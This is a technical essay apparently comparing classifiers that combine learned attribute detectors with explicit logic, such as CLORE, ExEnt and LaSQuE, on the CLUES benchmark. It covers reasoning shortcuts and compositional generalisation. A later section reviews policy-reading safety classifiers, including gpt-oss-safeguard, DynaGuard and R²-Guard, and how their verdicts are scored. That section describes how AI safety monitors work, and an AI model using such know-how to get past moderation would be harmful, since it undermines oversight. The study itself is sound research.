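CLORE computes AND as an exact minimum over attribute scores, but those scores come from a learned matching step. Learned networks also pick out the attributes, weight the templates and set the certainty value, and all of these affect the label. The rule therefore fairly clearly implies that the exact AND should help when familiar attributes appear in a new combination and the detectors still work. It offers no protection when the photographs come from a different camera, or when odd wording leads CLORE to the wrong template. This is an inference from the rule, not a result reported in the CLORE paper.

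Rocha and colleagues also derive a bound on how errors build up through a chain of n steps:

final error ≤ ε₁L₂L₃…Lₙ + ε₂L₃…Lₙ + … + εₙ.

Here εₖ is the error that step k introduces, and Lₖ is the largest factor by which step k can magnify a difference in its input. An exact step has ε = 0. CLORE's minimum also has L = 1 if we measure error by the largest error in any one score, so it neither adds nor magnifies errors. This is a modest guarantee that ExEnt lacks. CLORE's certainty step can magnify errors, because it multiplies any error in the log-odds by the certainty value, which averaged well above 1 for the quantifiers Han and colleagues checked. This multiplication can change the order of two explanations only if their certainties differ.

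Rocha and colleagues defend the claim that exactness is necessary for generalising beyond the training data as the best available account of which systems succeed and which fail, though they say it is not a theorem. The claim is plausible, but close to being true by definition, if generalising means agreeing with the true process at any distance from the data. It is too strong if giving correct answers often enough to be useful also counts as generalising.

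A classifier only has to put each input on the right side of a boundary, so it can be correct even when its numerical estimate is inaccurate. Suppose the question is whether x² is greater than 20. The network that continues along 6x − 9 is wrong for values of x between about 4.47 and 4.83, but right for every larger value, even though its estimate of x² gets steadily worse.

The results of Redhardt and colleagues are a harder case for the criterion. Their tasks multiply the inputs by the strengths of the chosen modules, which a ReLU network can only approximate. Performance on withheld combinations still improved as the networks and the number of training tasks grew, and became nearly perfect. Rocha and colleagues list steady improvement with scale, on a process the network cannot represent exactly, among the findings that would refute them. They could fairly reply that each input and each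 module strength stayed within its training range, so only the combinations were new. But handling new combinations is much of what rule-composing classifiers are supposed to do well.

A weaker version of the criterion holds up better. Rocha and colleagues cite a comparison on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, in which networks of the same design either wrote a program to solve each puzzle or predicted the answer directly. Programs did better on precise calculations and on puzzles that combined several concepts, while direct prediction did better on fuzzier perceptual puzzles. This fits a division of labour in which rules combine the outputs of perceptual networks.

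### Right labels from wrong attributes

That division of labour works only if the network's attributes mean what they mean in the rule, and correct labels don't ensure this. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari et al., 2023) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Its network is trained on scenes labelled only "stop" or "go", so it can get every label right while its "red light" detector responds to pedestrians. If the detectors are then reused in an ambulance, which is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive on when a pedestrian is in the road.

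In the notation of *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026), β is the rule that turns attributes into a label and α is a relabelling of the attributes. A reasoning shortcut is possible when β(α(c)) = β(c) for all attribute combinations c in the data, even though α changes some of them. The labels are then the same with or without the relabelling, so they can't be used to determine whether the system has learned the original attributes or the relabelled ones. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, and collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't solve it.

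Marconato and colleagues proved a formula that counts these relabellings. Two attributes, pedestrian and red light, give four kinds of scene. The empty scene must stay empty, because it is the only one labelled "go". Each of the other three can be relabelled as any of those three, so 3³ = 27 relabellings give the right label for every scene. Only one of them also gets the attributes right, and the other 26 are shortcuts. For the sage thrasher's AND of three attributes, the same count gives 7⁷ = 823,543, again with only one correct.

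Far fewer assignments give perfect labels if each detector can respond only to its own attribute, a property known as disentanglement. In both examples, only the correct assignment remains if training covers every combination. But if every training bird has either all three of the sage thrasher's attributes or none of them, seven assignments give perfect labels, and six of those are wrong. In one of the wrong assignments, the tail detector outputs yes for every bird. Ruling this out requires a training bird with the right bill and eyes but a short tail.

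Marconato and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with three methods that combine neural networks with logic. One task was to add two handwritten digits. The training data included every pair of digits, but only the sums were labelled. They trained each method until they had 30 nearly perfect models. Depending on the method, between 83% and 100% of these models had learned a shortcut, but none had when disentanglement was added. In a second version, training included only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each made up of two even or two odd digits. Disentanglement was no longer enough to prevent shortcuts, and one method scored 99.3 out of 100 on the sums but only 0.2 on the digits.

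Addition can fail in an even simpler way. Marra and colleagues describe a variant with three images, where the only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third. A network can satisfy this by reading every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. The shortcut remains even when the network reads each image separately and training includes every valid sum, because the rule itself allows it.

Shortcuts also occur outside toy problems. On real driving scenes with 21 attributes, a model guaranteed to obey the traffic rules scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on attributes. Training it on attribute labels as well raised the attribute score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. Choosing between the two models by action score alone would therefore favour the one with the lower attribute score.

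Attribute labels are the most direct remedy, but they are expensive. Another remedy is to train the same detectors on several rules. When the models had to predict both the sum and the product of two digits, they scored between 98 and 100 on the digits, compared with about 0 when they predicted only the sum. No single remedy worked for all three methods on the task with even and odd pairs.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) concludes that whether shortcuts can be ruled out depends on the rules, the coverage of the training data, the functions that the detectors can learn, and the training objective. Changing how networks are combined with logic isn't enough by itself, and the paper describes a remedy that doesn't need costly annotation as an open problem. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces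 shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as two attributes that can be swapped without changing any label. Checking pairs of attributes for such swaps is not sufficient. The paper constructs a case in which the rules distinguish the concepts, but a longer cycle, such as 1 passing for 2, 2 for 3 and 3 for 1, still satisfies every rule.

When the data do not determine what an attribute means, a well-designed system would at least express uncertainty about it. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* points out that models which treat attributes as independent instead commit to one meaning without evidence for it. Such a model's attribute scores would not show a reader that the meaning is ambiguous.

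CLORE learns from category labels without attribute labels, so in principle all of this applies to it. Phrases that recur across explanations give it some protection. If "long tail" appears with yellow eyes in one category and with brown eyes in another, a detector that confuses tails with eyes will get some labels wrong, much as the digit models did when they had to learn products too. Its language model also starts with some information about what the words mean. But if two phrases always occur together in the training explanations, the labels do little to help CLORE distinguish them. This too is an inference from the theory, and the size of the effect would have to be measured.

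### When ordinary networks can recombine what they know

Some theoretical results show that ordinary networks cannot generalise to certain new combinations, and others show that they can if the training data are varied enough.

In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) study kernel models, which predict from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs. Under some conditions, these models approximate neural networks well. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components the inputs share. They prove that the model's output for a new input is then a sum of values, one for each component or group of components that also occurred in training. For an unseen pair of attributes, the model can therefore only add a value for the first to a value for the second.

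Suppose that training covers birds with yellow eyes and a short tail, brown eyes and a long tail, and brown eyes and a short tail. A purely additive model scores the missing combination, yellow eyes and a long tail, by adding the first two scores and subtracting the third. If the category is "yellow eyes or a long tail", the score is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, which correctly places the bird in the category. If the category is "yellow eyes and a long tail", the score is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, which wrongly excludes it. No method could learn the second category from those three examples alone, because none of them belongs to it. An explanation of the category can supply the missing information, and an opaque classifier can receive one too.

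Models can also fail when they have all the information they need. A person who learns that A is equivalent to B and B to C can conclude that A is equivalent to C. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that their kernel models cannot make this inference, although they can infer that A is greater than C when A is greater than B and B is greater than C. Even on tasks that suit an additive model, training can go wrong. The model may store part of each answer as a fact about one particular combination, which leaves too little in the values it can reuse, or it may rely on a component that happened to go with the right answer in training. Experiments with several kinds of deep image network, on tasks that additive models can solve, matched the theory's predictions. Cleanly separated attributes therefore do not guarantee that a network will combine them correctly.

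Redhardt and colleagues are more optimistic. They described each task to the network in six ways, including a plain list of its modules, a verbal instruction and a set of worked examples. On withheld combinations of modules, the networks achieved an R² between 0.95 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect prediction. The plain list did no better than the verbal instruction, and worked examples still gave 0.97. When networks failed despite having the list, the information about the modules had faded in their deeper layers. An explicit list of modules was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation, at least in these artificial tasks.

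Their proof shows that a reasonably small network able to handle every combination exists, but not that training will find it. The experiments suggest that training often does, given enough variety. Task modules that were much more common than the rest caused no trouble, but rarely used ones led to a noticeable drop in performance. Redhardt's networks had no built-in modules, so these results make it hard to accept the argument of Jarvis and colleagues, based on a simplified mathematical model, that modular designs are necessary for systematic generalisation. Modular designs may still need less data, a more modest claim that is easier to defend.

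Uselis and colleagues help explain why variety matters so much. They looked for a "linearly factored" structure, in which a network's internal vector for a red square is roughly a vector for red plus a vector for square. They proved that when this structure is perfect and the individual vectors are suitably independent, two pairings per value are enough to learn a classifier that handles all the rest. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 of the 100 pairings. But the networks they trained from scratch developed a strongly linear structure only when trained on more than three quarters of the pairings. With fewer than a tenth, even the individual attributes were hard to recover. In between, the attributes were recoverable but did not combine in a regular way.

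A rule-composing classifier is given its method of combination, so it needs varied data only to learn its detectors. A detector for red that works on squares will work on circles only if the network represents red in much the same way for both, which is close to what linear factoring means. Large pretrained networks do this partly, and better for some attributes than others. In tests by Uselis and colleagues, CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, did best on colour, and DINOv2, trained on images alone, did best on attributes related to shape. A bird classifier built on CLIP might therefore cope well with yellow eyes in a new combination and much less well with a short, straight bill.

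## Tests on categories described only in words

In theory, explicit rules should help most when a new category recombines familiar attributes and its explanation mentions nearly everything that matters. Han and colleagues tested CLORE on CLUES-Real, the part of the *CLUES* benchmark that uses real data. In each of its 36 tasks, a classifier sorts the rows of a table into categories, such as poisonous and edible mushrooms. The classifier trains on labelled rows from 20 tasks, then sorts rows from the other 16 using only the explanations for those tasks.

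### Who wrote the explanations

For *CLUES*, Menon, Ghosh and Srivastava took 25 tasks from the public dataset collections UCI and Kaggle and made 11 more from Wikipedia tables. They cut most of the tables to five columns because people in a pilot study found tables with more columns hard to explain. They kept the columns most informative about the label, which makes the tasks better suited to short rules than the original data.

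Crowd workers acting as teachers each looked at 15 or 16 labelled rows and wrote at least two explanations, which they could test on new rows and revise. Other crowd workers, the students, then labelled rows using one teacher's explanations and no labelled examples. Teachers got 64% of the final test rows right and students got 55%. Most of the tasks have only two labels, so 55% is low, and the explanations probably left out much of what determines the label. The quality of the explanations also varied widely. On most tasks, students given the worst teacher's explanations did little better than guessing.

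In a separate test, people labelled up to 50 rows from each of the 16 test tasks, using the explanations of the teacher whose students had done best. They averaged about 70%. This isn't directly comparable with the models' scores, because a model gets every teacher's explanations, including the bad ones, and because people saw many rows of the same table and could adjust their understanding as they went. The students' 55% isn't directly comparable either, since it comes from the 27 tasks with crowd-written explanations, and the models trained on 20 of those.

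The other nine tasks come from Wikipedia tables with about five rows each. Menon, Ghosh and Srivastava wrote the explanations for these tasks themselves, and all nine tasks are in the test set, so crowd workers explained fewer than half of the test tasks. One of the researchers' explanations, "If the league is W-PSL then its type is women's soccer", is so direct that a classifier can apply it almost as a lookup.

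### CLORE's lead

Han and colleagues trained each classifier on the real training tasks alone, and also on those tasks after pre-training on the benchmark's artificial tasks. The table shows percentage accuracy on the 16 test tasks.

| Classifier | Real tasks only | Artificial tasks first |
|---|---|---|
| CLORE | 57.4 | 55.2 |
| ExEnt | 54.8 | 52.7 |
| CLORE-plain (adds the attribute scores) | 45.8 | 49.8 |
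| RoBERTa-sim (compares whole sentences) | 45.1 | 46.3 |

CLORE comes first in both columns. It leads ExEnt by about 2.5 points with or without pre-training, but its lead over CLORE-plain falls from 11.6 points to 5.4 with pre-training.

The second column is hard to interpret. *CLUES* reports that pre-training on artificial tasks raised ExEnt's relative advantage over a model without explanations from 18% to as much as 39%, whereas Han and colleagues found that it lowered ExEnt's score by about two points. The amount of pre-training may explain the difference. In Glaciohound's public code for CLORE, the pre-training command specifies a single round of ten batches, or 1,280 examples, compared with about 32,000 in the standard *CLUES* training run. If the published figures come from settings like those in the code, they are weak evidence of what thorough pre-training would do for CLORE.

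To find the source of CLORE's lead, Han and colleagues sorted the test tasks by the share of each task's explanations that mention more than one attribute. On tasks with only single-attribute explanations, CLORE and ExEnt were about equally accurate. As the share rose, CLORE's accuracy stayed roughly level while ExEnt's fell, as we would expect if the lead came from the logical structure.

*Leveraging Multiple Teachers for Test-Time Adaptation of Language-Guided Classifiers* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) offers some independent support for the second half of this finding. It lists ExEnt's accuracy when given one explanation at a time. In the car task, which is to judge how acceptable a car is, accuracy averages 18.4% for the six single-attribute explanations and 7.3% for the three that combine attributes. For travel insurance, the averages are about 43% and 37%. But an explanation with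 two conditions also applies to fewer rows, so it would be less useful by itself even to a model that interpreted it perfectly.

Han and colleagues also varied T, the maximum number of attributes CLORE looks for. Accuracy was generally highest at two or three. With T = 1, CLORE has no attributes to combine and becomes a simple similarity model. They suspect that with T = 4, the longer list of templates lets CLORE overfit, or fit chance features of the training explanations. The peak is consistent with the idea that combining attributes helps, but it also shows that more structure is not always better with only a few hundred explanations for training.

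### Sixteen tasks and very few rows

Wei and colleagues left out ten of the 16 test tasks from their own experiments because each had fewer than ten test rows. These small tasks hardly affect overall accuracy if it is calculated as the share of all test rows that a classifier gets right, but if it is an average over tasks, a table with five rows counts as much as one with 398.

The 54.8% in the table must be an average over tasks. On the six larger tasks, ExEnt got 539 of 1,624 rows right, or about 33%. The ten small tasks have at most 90 rows in total, so even if ExEnt got all of those right, its accuracy over all rows would be below 37%. The public code also supports this. According to its GitHub page, *ExEnt*, the program writes a separate test score for each task and chooses the best model by validation accuracy averaged over tasks.

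One row in a five-row task therefore counts for 20 points on that task and 1.25 points on the average of 16 tasks. A row in the travel insurance task counts for less than 0.02 points. Two more correct answers in the smallest tables would produce a gain about as large as CLORE's 2.6-point lead over ExEnt.

To estimate how much chance affects the scores, suppose the ten small tasks have five rows each and a classifier gets about two thirds of those rows right. Chance in these rows alone then gives its overall score a standard deviation of about 4 points. The error in the difference between two classifiers may be smaller, because classifiers tested on the same rows share some of that chance variation, but chance could still easily produce a gap of 2.6 points. The gap of 11.6 points between CLORE and CLORE-plain is more convincing, although it too amounts to only nine rows in the smallest tables.

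Training also adds randomness, because a network starts from partly random numbers and sees its examples in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. Han and colleagues used only one seed, so their results don't show how much CLORE's score would vary with other seeds. It could vary a lot, since when Wei and colleagues trained a variant of ExEnt three times, its accuracy on the liver patient task had a standard deviation of 7.8 points.

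The analysis by share of compositional explanations still has some value because it compares the two classifiers on the same tasks. But it has only 16 data points, several of them at zero, and most of the tasks are tiny. The direct explanations that Menon, Ghosh and Srivastava wrote for the small tables also tend to mention only one attribute, so the tasks with compositional explanations are likely to be the large, noisy ones with crowd-written sentences. ExEnt's decline could therefore be due to bad explanations as much as complicated ones.

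### How little ExEnt gets from its explanations

The results on the six larger tasks are disappointing. In the table below, the third column shows the expected score from choosing labels at random, and the last column shows the score from always choosing the most common label. All figures are percentages except the number of rows.

| Task | Test rows | Random choice | ExEnt | Always the commonest label |
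|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 275 | 50 | 46.9 | 55.3 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 195 | 50 | 32.8 | 67.7 |
| Cars | 346 | 25 | 10.7 | 71.7 |
| Contraceptive choice | 295 | 33.3 | 42.7 | 43.4 |
| Liver patients | 115 | 50 | 48.7 | 67.8 |
| Travel insurance | 398 | 50 | 31.9 | 65.8 |
| Average | | 43.1 | 35.6 | about 62 |

The last column is inferred from the pattern of scores in Wei and colleagues. On travel insurance, for example, several quite different models score exactly 34.2% and others 65.8%. The two scores add up to 100%, as they would if the first group had given every row one label and the second group had given every row the other. The recurring scores on the other tasks follow the same pattern.

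ExEnt does worse than random choice on five of the six tasks. A classifier that understood useful explanations should at least beat random choice, though it would be unfair to expect 62%, because a classifier without labelled examples can't know which label is most common. If the ExEnt that Han and colleagues tested behaved similarly, it must have averaged about 66% on the ten small tasks to reach 54.8% overall. The headline score therefore mostly reflects success on tiny tables, nine of which have explanations written by the researchers who built the benchmark.

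The explanations cause some of the errors. None of the nine sentences for the car task assigns the label "unacceptable", although about 72% of the test cars have it. Some of the travel insurance sentences contradict each other. One teacher wrote that people who have never travelled abroad are more likely to have bought insurance, and another that most such people do not buy it. Used alone, the first sentence gives 34.2% and the second 77.1%. ExEnt averages the scores from all 31 explanations for the task and gets 31.9%, much less than the second sentence gives alone.

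ExEnt also seems to interpret explanations poorly. Two of the insurance explanations are identical except that one begins "Frequent flyer" and the other, by mistake, "Frequently flyer". The correct version gives 29.6% and the one with the mistake 65.6%. Both have the same logic, so the logic can't explain the difference.

Wei and colleagues built a system called TALC to make better use of conflicting explanations. It uses ExEnt to label each unlabelled test row once for every explanation. Without access to the correct labels, TALC then estimates how reliable each explanation is from how these provisional labels agree and disagree, and takes a weighted vote. Average accuracy rose from 35.6% to 38.9%, compared with 36.0% for a simple majority vote and 36.8% for training ExEnt further on its own answers.

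TALC's largest gain was on tic-tac-toe, where accuracy rose from 32.8% to 41.1%, which is still below random choice. The gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers searched for the best training settings separately for each task. They also tested the system with the labels reversed in the three best explanations for every task. Average accuracy fell from 38.8% to 31.5%, as it should, but accuracy on the car task rose from 16.5% to 21.4%.

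A few labelled examples help far more. When Wei and colleagues trained ExEnt on just four labelled rows from each new task, its average accuracy rose from 35.6% to 53.3%. With 32 rows it reached 59.5%, which is still no better than always giving the most common label. They attribute ExEnt's weakness to a strong imbalance in the labels it predicts. Four rows may be enough to correct that imbalance, though they are too few to teach a classifier much about livers or banknotes.

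CLORE's scores on these six tasks alone would be useful. Its reliance on the best-fitting explanation could help where only one sentence is good, or hurt where one of 31 sentences is carelessly written.

### LaSQuE's gain without AND or OR

The team that created the benchmark later improved on ExEnt with *LaSQuE* (Ghosh, Menon and Srivastava, 2022). *LaSQuE* keeps ExEnt's basic design, with its scores for entailment (e), contradiction (k) and neutrality (n), and adds three things, none of which involves a tree of AND and OR.

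The first is a strength for quantifiers such as "usually" and "rarely". Each gets a probability q, and LaSQuE uses it to mix the entailment and contradiction scores. If an explanation assigns a label, the scores are

assigned label: q·e + (1 − q)·k + n/L

every other label: q·k + (1 − q)·e + n/L

where L is the number of labels. The difference between the two is (2q − 1)(e − k). An explanation without a quantifier has q = 1 and keeps its full effect. Suppose e = 4 and k = −2, which gives a lead of 6 at full strength. With "usually" at 0.7, the lead shrinks to 2.4. With "often" at 0.5, it disappears. With "rarely" at 0.1, it becomes −4.8, so "red mushrooms are rarely poisonous" counts against "poisonous" when the mushroom is red. CLORE's certainty value changes how strongly an explanation counts but, as long as it is positive, cannot reverse its direction like this.

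LaSQuE learns these probabilities during training. In one version, the researchers also told it the order of the quantifiers, for instance that "likely" is stronger than "often", and penalised it for getting the order wrong. (The formula in the preprint seems to have a sign reversed, since it gives the lower penalty to the wrong order. The learned values came out the right way round, so this is probably a misprint.)

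LaSQuE also replaces ExEnt's plain average over explanations with a weighted one. A small network sets the weights, so a vague or confusing explanation can count for less. The researchers trained LaSQuE on a curriculum that moved from easier tasks to harder ones. For the real tasks, the curriculum began with the benchmark's artificial tasks, followed by real tasks with two labels and then those with more.

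LaSQuE scored 61.9% on the 16 test tasks, a relative improvement of 12.7% over ExEnt. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.005), though the problem of tiny tables applies here too. T0-3B, a general instruction-following language model, scored 52.6% with the explanations in its prompt. It has 24 times as many parameters as LaSQuE, so LaSQuE's design and its training on this kind of task evidently made up for its much smaller size.

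The training matters a great deal when we compare LaSQuE with CLORE.

| Training | CLORE | ExEnt | LaSQuE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tasks only | 57.4 | 54.8 | No better than the baselines |
| Artificial tasks first | 55.2 | 52.7 | About 58.6 |
| Artificial, then two-label, then multi-label tasks | Not tested | Not tested | 61.9 |

Without the artificial tasks, LaSQuE did not beat the older models. Ghosh and colleagues think the real tasks have too few explanations for a model to learn both what the quantifiers mean and how to classify. CLORE leads when the artificial tasks are left out, but LaSQuE leads after pre-training on them, although the two teams probably used very different amounts of pre-training.

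A classifier can therefore gain as much as CLORE does without a logical structure. CLORE's lead over ExEnt may not even come from its logical structure, because CLORE's certainty values and its use of the best explanation resemble two of LaSQuE's additions. Either of these features, or chance, could account for the 2.6-point lead.

The comparison with CLORE-plain is better evidence for the structure, but some of the 11.6 points could come from leaving out extra attributes rather than from AND and OR. If an explanation mentions one attribute and the system looks for three, CLORE-plain adds in the other two, which may be stray words, while CLORE can ignore them. A version that added only the attributes in the chosen template would separate the two effects.

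Built-in structure may partly substitute for training data. CLORE does not have to learn how to combine attributes, so a few hundred explanations are enough, while LaSQuE needs many artificial examples first and then outperforms CLORE. This would fit the theory, but the evidence comes from only a handful of runs. Ghosh and colleagues found that their curriculum helped least on explanations with AND and OR, and they suggest modelling these operators explicitly. A classifier could do this and also train on artificial examples.

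### Classifiers that apply a written policy

The same problem has since arisen in practice in content moderation. A website or an AI company writes a policy on what its users may post or ask for, and a classifier has to apply it to each case. The traditional method is to collect thousands of cases, have people label them under the policy, and train a classifier on the labels. The newer method gives the classifier the policy itself as input, much as ExEnt is given an explanation.

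OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) introduces two models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The developer supplies a policy and a text, and the model writes out its reasoning before labelling the text. In OpenAI's internal test, a model received several policies at once and had to classify each text correctly under all of them. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that the models were more accurate on this test than gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* gives the figures as 46.3% for the larger safeguard model and 43.2% for GPT-5.

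These scores look poor beside ordinary accuracy figures because one mistake under any policy makes the whole answer wrong. If each text came with five policies and mistakes were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy per policy and 43.2% to about 85%. The advantage over the general model would then be only about one point per policy, though that is still notable for a smaller model.

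According to Maginative, OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can outperform the policy-reading models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the policy-reading models where developers lack the samples to train a good classifier for each risk, where the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, or where explaining a label well matters more than producing it quickly.

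In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge text against user-defined policies. They found these models more accurate than fixed-category models, even on traditional safety categories. On free-form policies, the models were competitive with the leading reasoning models of the time and ran in a fraction of the time those models took.

The two findings are compatible. OpenAI's caveat concerns a dedicated classifier trained on plentiful labels for the exact task it will do. A fixed-category safety model is supplied for general use and may be applied to data quite unlike its training data. Such models can perform very unevenly across test sets. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports that the smallest version of one of them, Qwen3Guard, averages an F1 score of 76.2 on ten standard sets of prompts, with scores ranging from 12.6 to 95.8. F1 rewards both finding the harmful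 cases and avoiding false alarms. DynaGuard also learned from labelled examples, but these covered many policies, so it could learn how to apply a policy as well as what one policy forbids. CLUES-Real similarly trains classifiers on 20 tasks and tests them on others.

These models read the policy and combine their findings inside the network, which makes them closer to ExEnt than to CLORE, where a fixed AND or OR combines the findings. Their chain of reasoning is easy to read, but nothing in the design forces the label to follow from it. *YuFeng-XGuard* produces its label first, as a single token, and writes an explanation afterwards only if asked.

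*R²-Guard* (2024) is much closer to a rule-composing classifier. It has a separate learned detector for each category of harm and combines their outputs through safety rules compiled into a probabilistic model. It uses two kinds of model, one of which is a Markov logic network that gives each rule a weight. A possible state of affairs becomes e^w times as probable for each rule of weight w that it satisfies.

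For example, suppose a detector gives a probability of 0.8 that a text contains instructions for making a weapon, and a rule of weight 2 states that such texts are unsafe. There are four possible states, and only one of them, "instructions but safe", breaks the rule. It keeps a weight of 0.8. The other three get a factor of e², about 7.39:

- instructions and unsafe: 0.8 × 7.39 = 5.91
- no instructions and unsafe: 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48
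- no instructions and safe: 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48

The two unsafe states account for 7.39 of the total of 9.67, so the probability that the text is unsafe is about 76%. Without the rule or any other evidence, it would be 50%. Several weak signals can add up in such a network, but not under CLORE's minimum and maximum. A rule can also have exceptions, because breaking it makes a state less likely but not impossible.

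*R²-Guard* reports better results across several datasets than commercial moderation services, models such as LlamaGuard that were fine-tuned on labelled examples, and a language model prompted to reason step by step. That language model was Llama2-7b-chat, which is weak by present standards, so the result doesn't show that explicit rules would beat a current reasoning model. The most informative comparison is with an ensemble that pooled the outputs of the same category detectors without using rules, and did worse. Because both methods used the same detectors, this is a cleaner test of explicit structure than the comparison between CLORE and ExEnt.

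### When the policy changes

The main attraction of a classifier that reads a written policy is that it can adapt when the policy changes. A classifier trained on labels has the old policy built into its parameters, so a website that decides to allow nudity in works of art has to relabel the affected cases and train the classifier again. With a policy-reading model, the website only has to edit a paragraph of the policy. According to Maginative, this takes hours instead of weeks.

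Some fixed-category models can be partly adapted to a new policy. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), a user of Llama Guard can exempt one of its 14 categories, but has to retrain the model to redefine the categories. Adding the new policy to the prompt may not help much either. *AdaGuard* (2026) gave Qwen3Guard each policy as context in its comparisons, but the model still answered using its own fixed categories. The researchers therefore had to count both its "unsafe" and its "controversial" verdicts as violations, which only roughly matches the policy.

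Models can learn to base their judgements on the stated policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* describes a method that first teaches a model to understand images, then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to teach it to judge them under a given policy. Training uses five quite different policies. An image that is unsafe under one can be safe under another, so the model can't succeed by memorising which images are bad. The paper reports that the resulting model can apply policies it did not train on. The variety of policies serves the same purpose as the variety of attribute pairings in the experiments on composition.

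In a system built like *R²-Guard*, someone who wants to treat two existing categories differently can edit a rule or its weight and see exactly what they have changed. But a new category needs a new detector, which usually means new labelled examples, whereas a model that reads the policy can attempt the new category straight away from its description. Composing rules therefore helps most when a policy change rearranges concepts the system already detects.

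A correct verdict also doesn't show that a model has applied the new policy correctly. Suppose a policy forbids both sharing home addresses and selling medicines, and a post does only the first. A model that flags it for selling medicines reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. *AdaGuard* names the rules that a text breaks, and the tests compare its list, along with those from GPT-5.2 and Gemini, with the correct one. DynaGuard and Qwen3Guard return only an overall verdict, so they can't be scored this way. The test is too strict, because it rejects a list of the right rules in the wrong order, which is only a formatting mistake.

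Reading a policy for every case takes time. Maginative reports that OpenAI devoted up to 16% of its total computation to safety reasoning in some recent launches. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reduces the reading with a tree of policies that users can edit, covering areas such as privacy, cybersecurity and legal compliance. The model first uses the tree to find the policy that applies, then judges the case under that policy alone. In tests on AI agents, a separate part of the system that grants or refuses permission for actions took an average of 1.33 seconds per task, compared with 4.80 seconds for a fine-tuned language model acting as judge. Hu and colleagues observed no policy violations with either, so this test shows a gain in speed but not which one judges better. The tree is explicit and easy to change, but it only selects the policy, and a neural network still decides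 whether the case breaks it.

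## Tests in which the true rule is known

When a classifier mislabels a liver patient in CLUES-Real, it may have misread the explanation, or the explanation may have been wrong. The score doesn't show which happened, because nobody has a complete rule for the condition. An experimenter can avoid this by writing the rule first and generating the labels from it. The rule might be "a bird is a dax if it has yellow eyes and a long tail", where "dax" is an invented species. A program then generates a thousand birds, labels them with the rule, and gives the classifier the same rule as its explanation.

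The experimenter can change the AND in the rule to an OR without changing the vocabulary, the attributes or the number of birds. If accuracy then falls, the change of operator is almost certainly the reason. The experimenter also knows the correct intermediate steps, and so can check whether a right answer came from the right attributes.

The drawback is that a dax is defined entirely by its rule. The explanation omits no relevant feature, such as a streaked breast, and whether a tail counts as long does not depend on the family. Theory suggests that explicit rules should do best under these conditions. Success therefore shows that a system can compose attributes, but not that natural categories are made of such compositions. Many systems in these tests also receive the true rule in a form a computer can run, while end-to-end systems have to infer it from words or examples. This difference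 can account for part of any advantage the rule-based systems show.

### Artificial tables

CLUES-Synthetic, the artificial part of *CLUES*, has tables about five subjects: invented birds, invented animals, rainfall, basketball leagues and bonds. A program fills in the values at random, uses a rule to label the rows, and writes an explanation from a template, such as "If number of hands equal to 2, then foo". In the standard split, classifiers train on the animals, birds and rainfall, and are tested on the leagues and bonds, which have new attributes but use logical forms seen in training.

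To see which forms of rule cause difficulty, the researchers generated 100 tasks of each of 48 types and trained a separate ExEnt model on each type. They compared ExEnt, which received the rule in words, with a RoBERTa model that received no explanations.

| Feature of the explanation | Example | ExEnt's gain from explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One condition | If hands equal to 2, then foo | Largest |
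| AND, OR or a nested mix | If hands equal to 2 and hair equal to yes, then foo | Smaller |
| Negation | If hands not equal to 2, then foo | Smaller |
| Quantifier | If hands equal to 2, then it is usually foo | About none |

The 48 types group AND with OR, so the results don't show which is harder. The sets of nested tasks also include some simpler rules, which probably makes nesting look easier than it is.

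Explanations stopped helping once they contained quantifiers. Much of this follows from how the program makes the labels, not from a failure to understand the quantifiers. For "usually", the program keeps the rule's label with probability 0.7 and otherwise swaps it for another. With two labels and one rule, even a classifier that understood the explanation perfectly would be right only 70% of the time. "Often" has a probability of 0.5, which makes the explanation useless, and "sometimes" has 0.3, so the best strategy is to give the opposite answer. If the benchmark's 15 quantifiers were equally common, a classifier that applied every rule perfectly but ignored the quantifiers would be right about 53% of the time, and one that also knew all the probabilities would reach 79%.

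These probabilities only loosely match ordinary English usage. "Frequently" has the same value as "sometimes", and a row that fails a rule's condition counts towards the other labels, so "if" effectively means "if and only if".

LaSQuE learns a strength for each quantifier. Ghosh and colleagues found that a version given the order of the quantifiers beat ExEnt by 5.2 percentage points on average across the 48 types. A version that learned the strengths from the labels alone gained only 2 points, so most of the improvement depended on being given the order.

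The researchers could also compare the learned strengths with the true ones. The best version learned roughly three levels (above 0.95, around 0.7 and close to 0), while the benchmark has seven. This did little harm because, with two labels, it matters mainly whether a strength is above or below 0.5.

The absolute scores are still poor. In one comparison, LaSQuE reached 50.7% when it weighted the explanations and 46.0% when it averaged them. Guessing gives about 42% on the benchmark's standard tasks. A short program that applied the written rules would make almost no mistakes on tasks without quantifiers.

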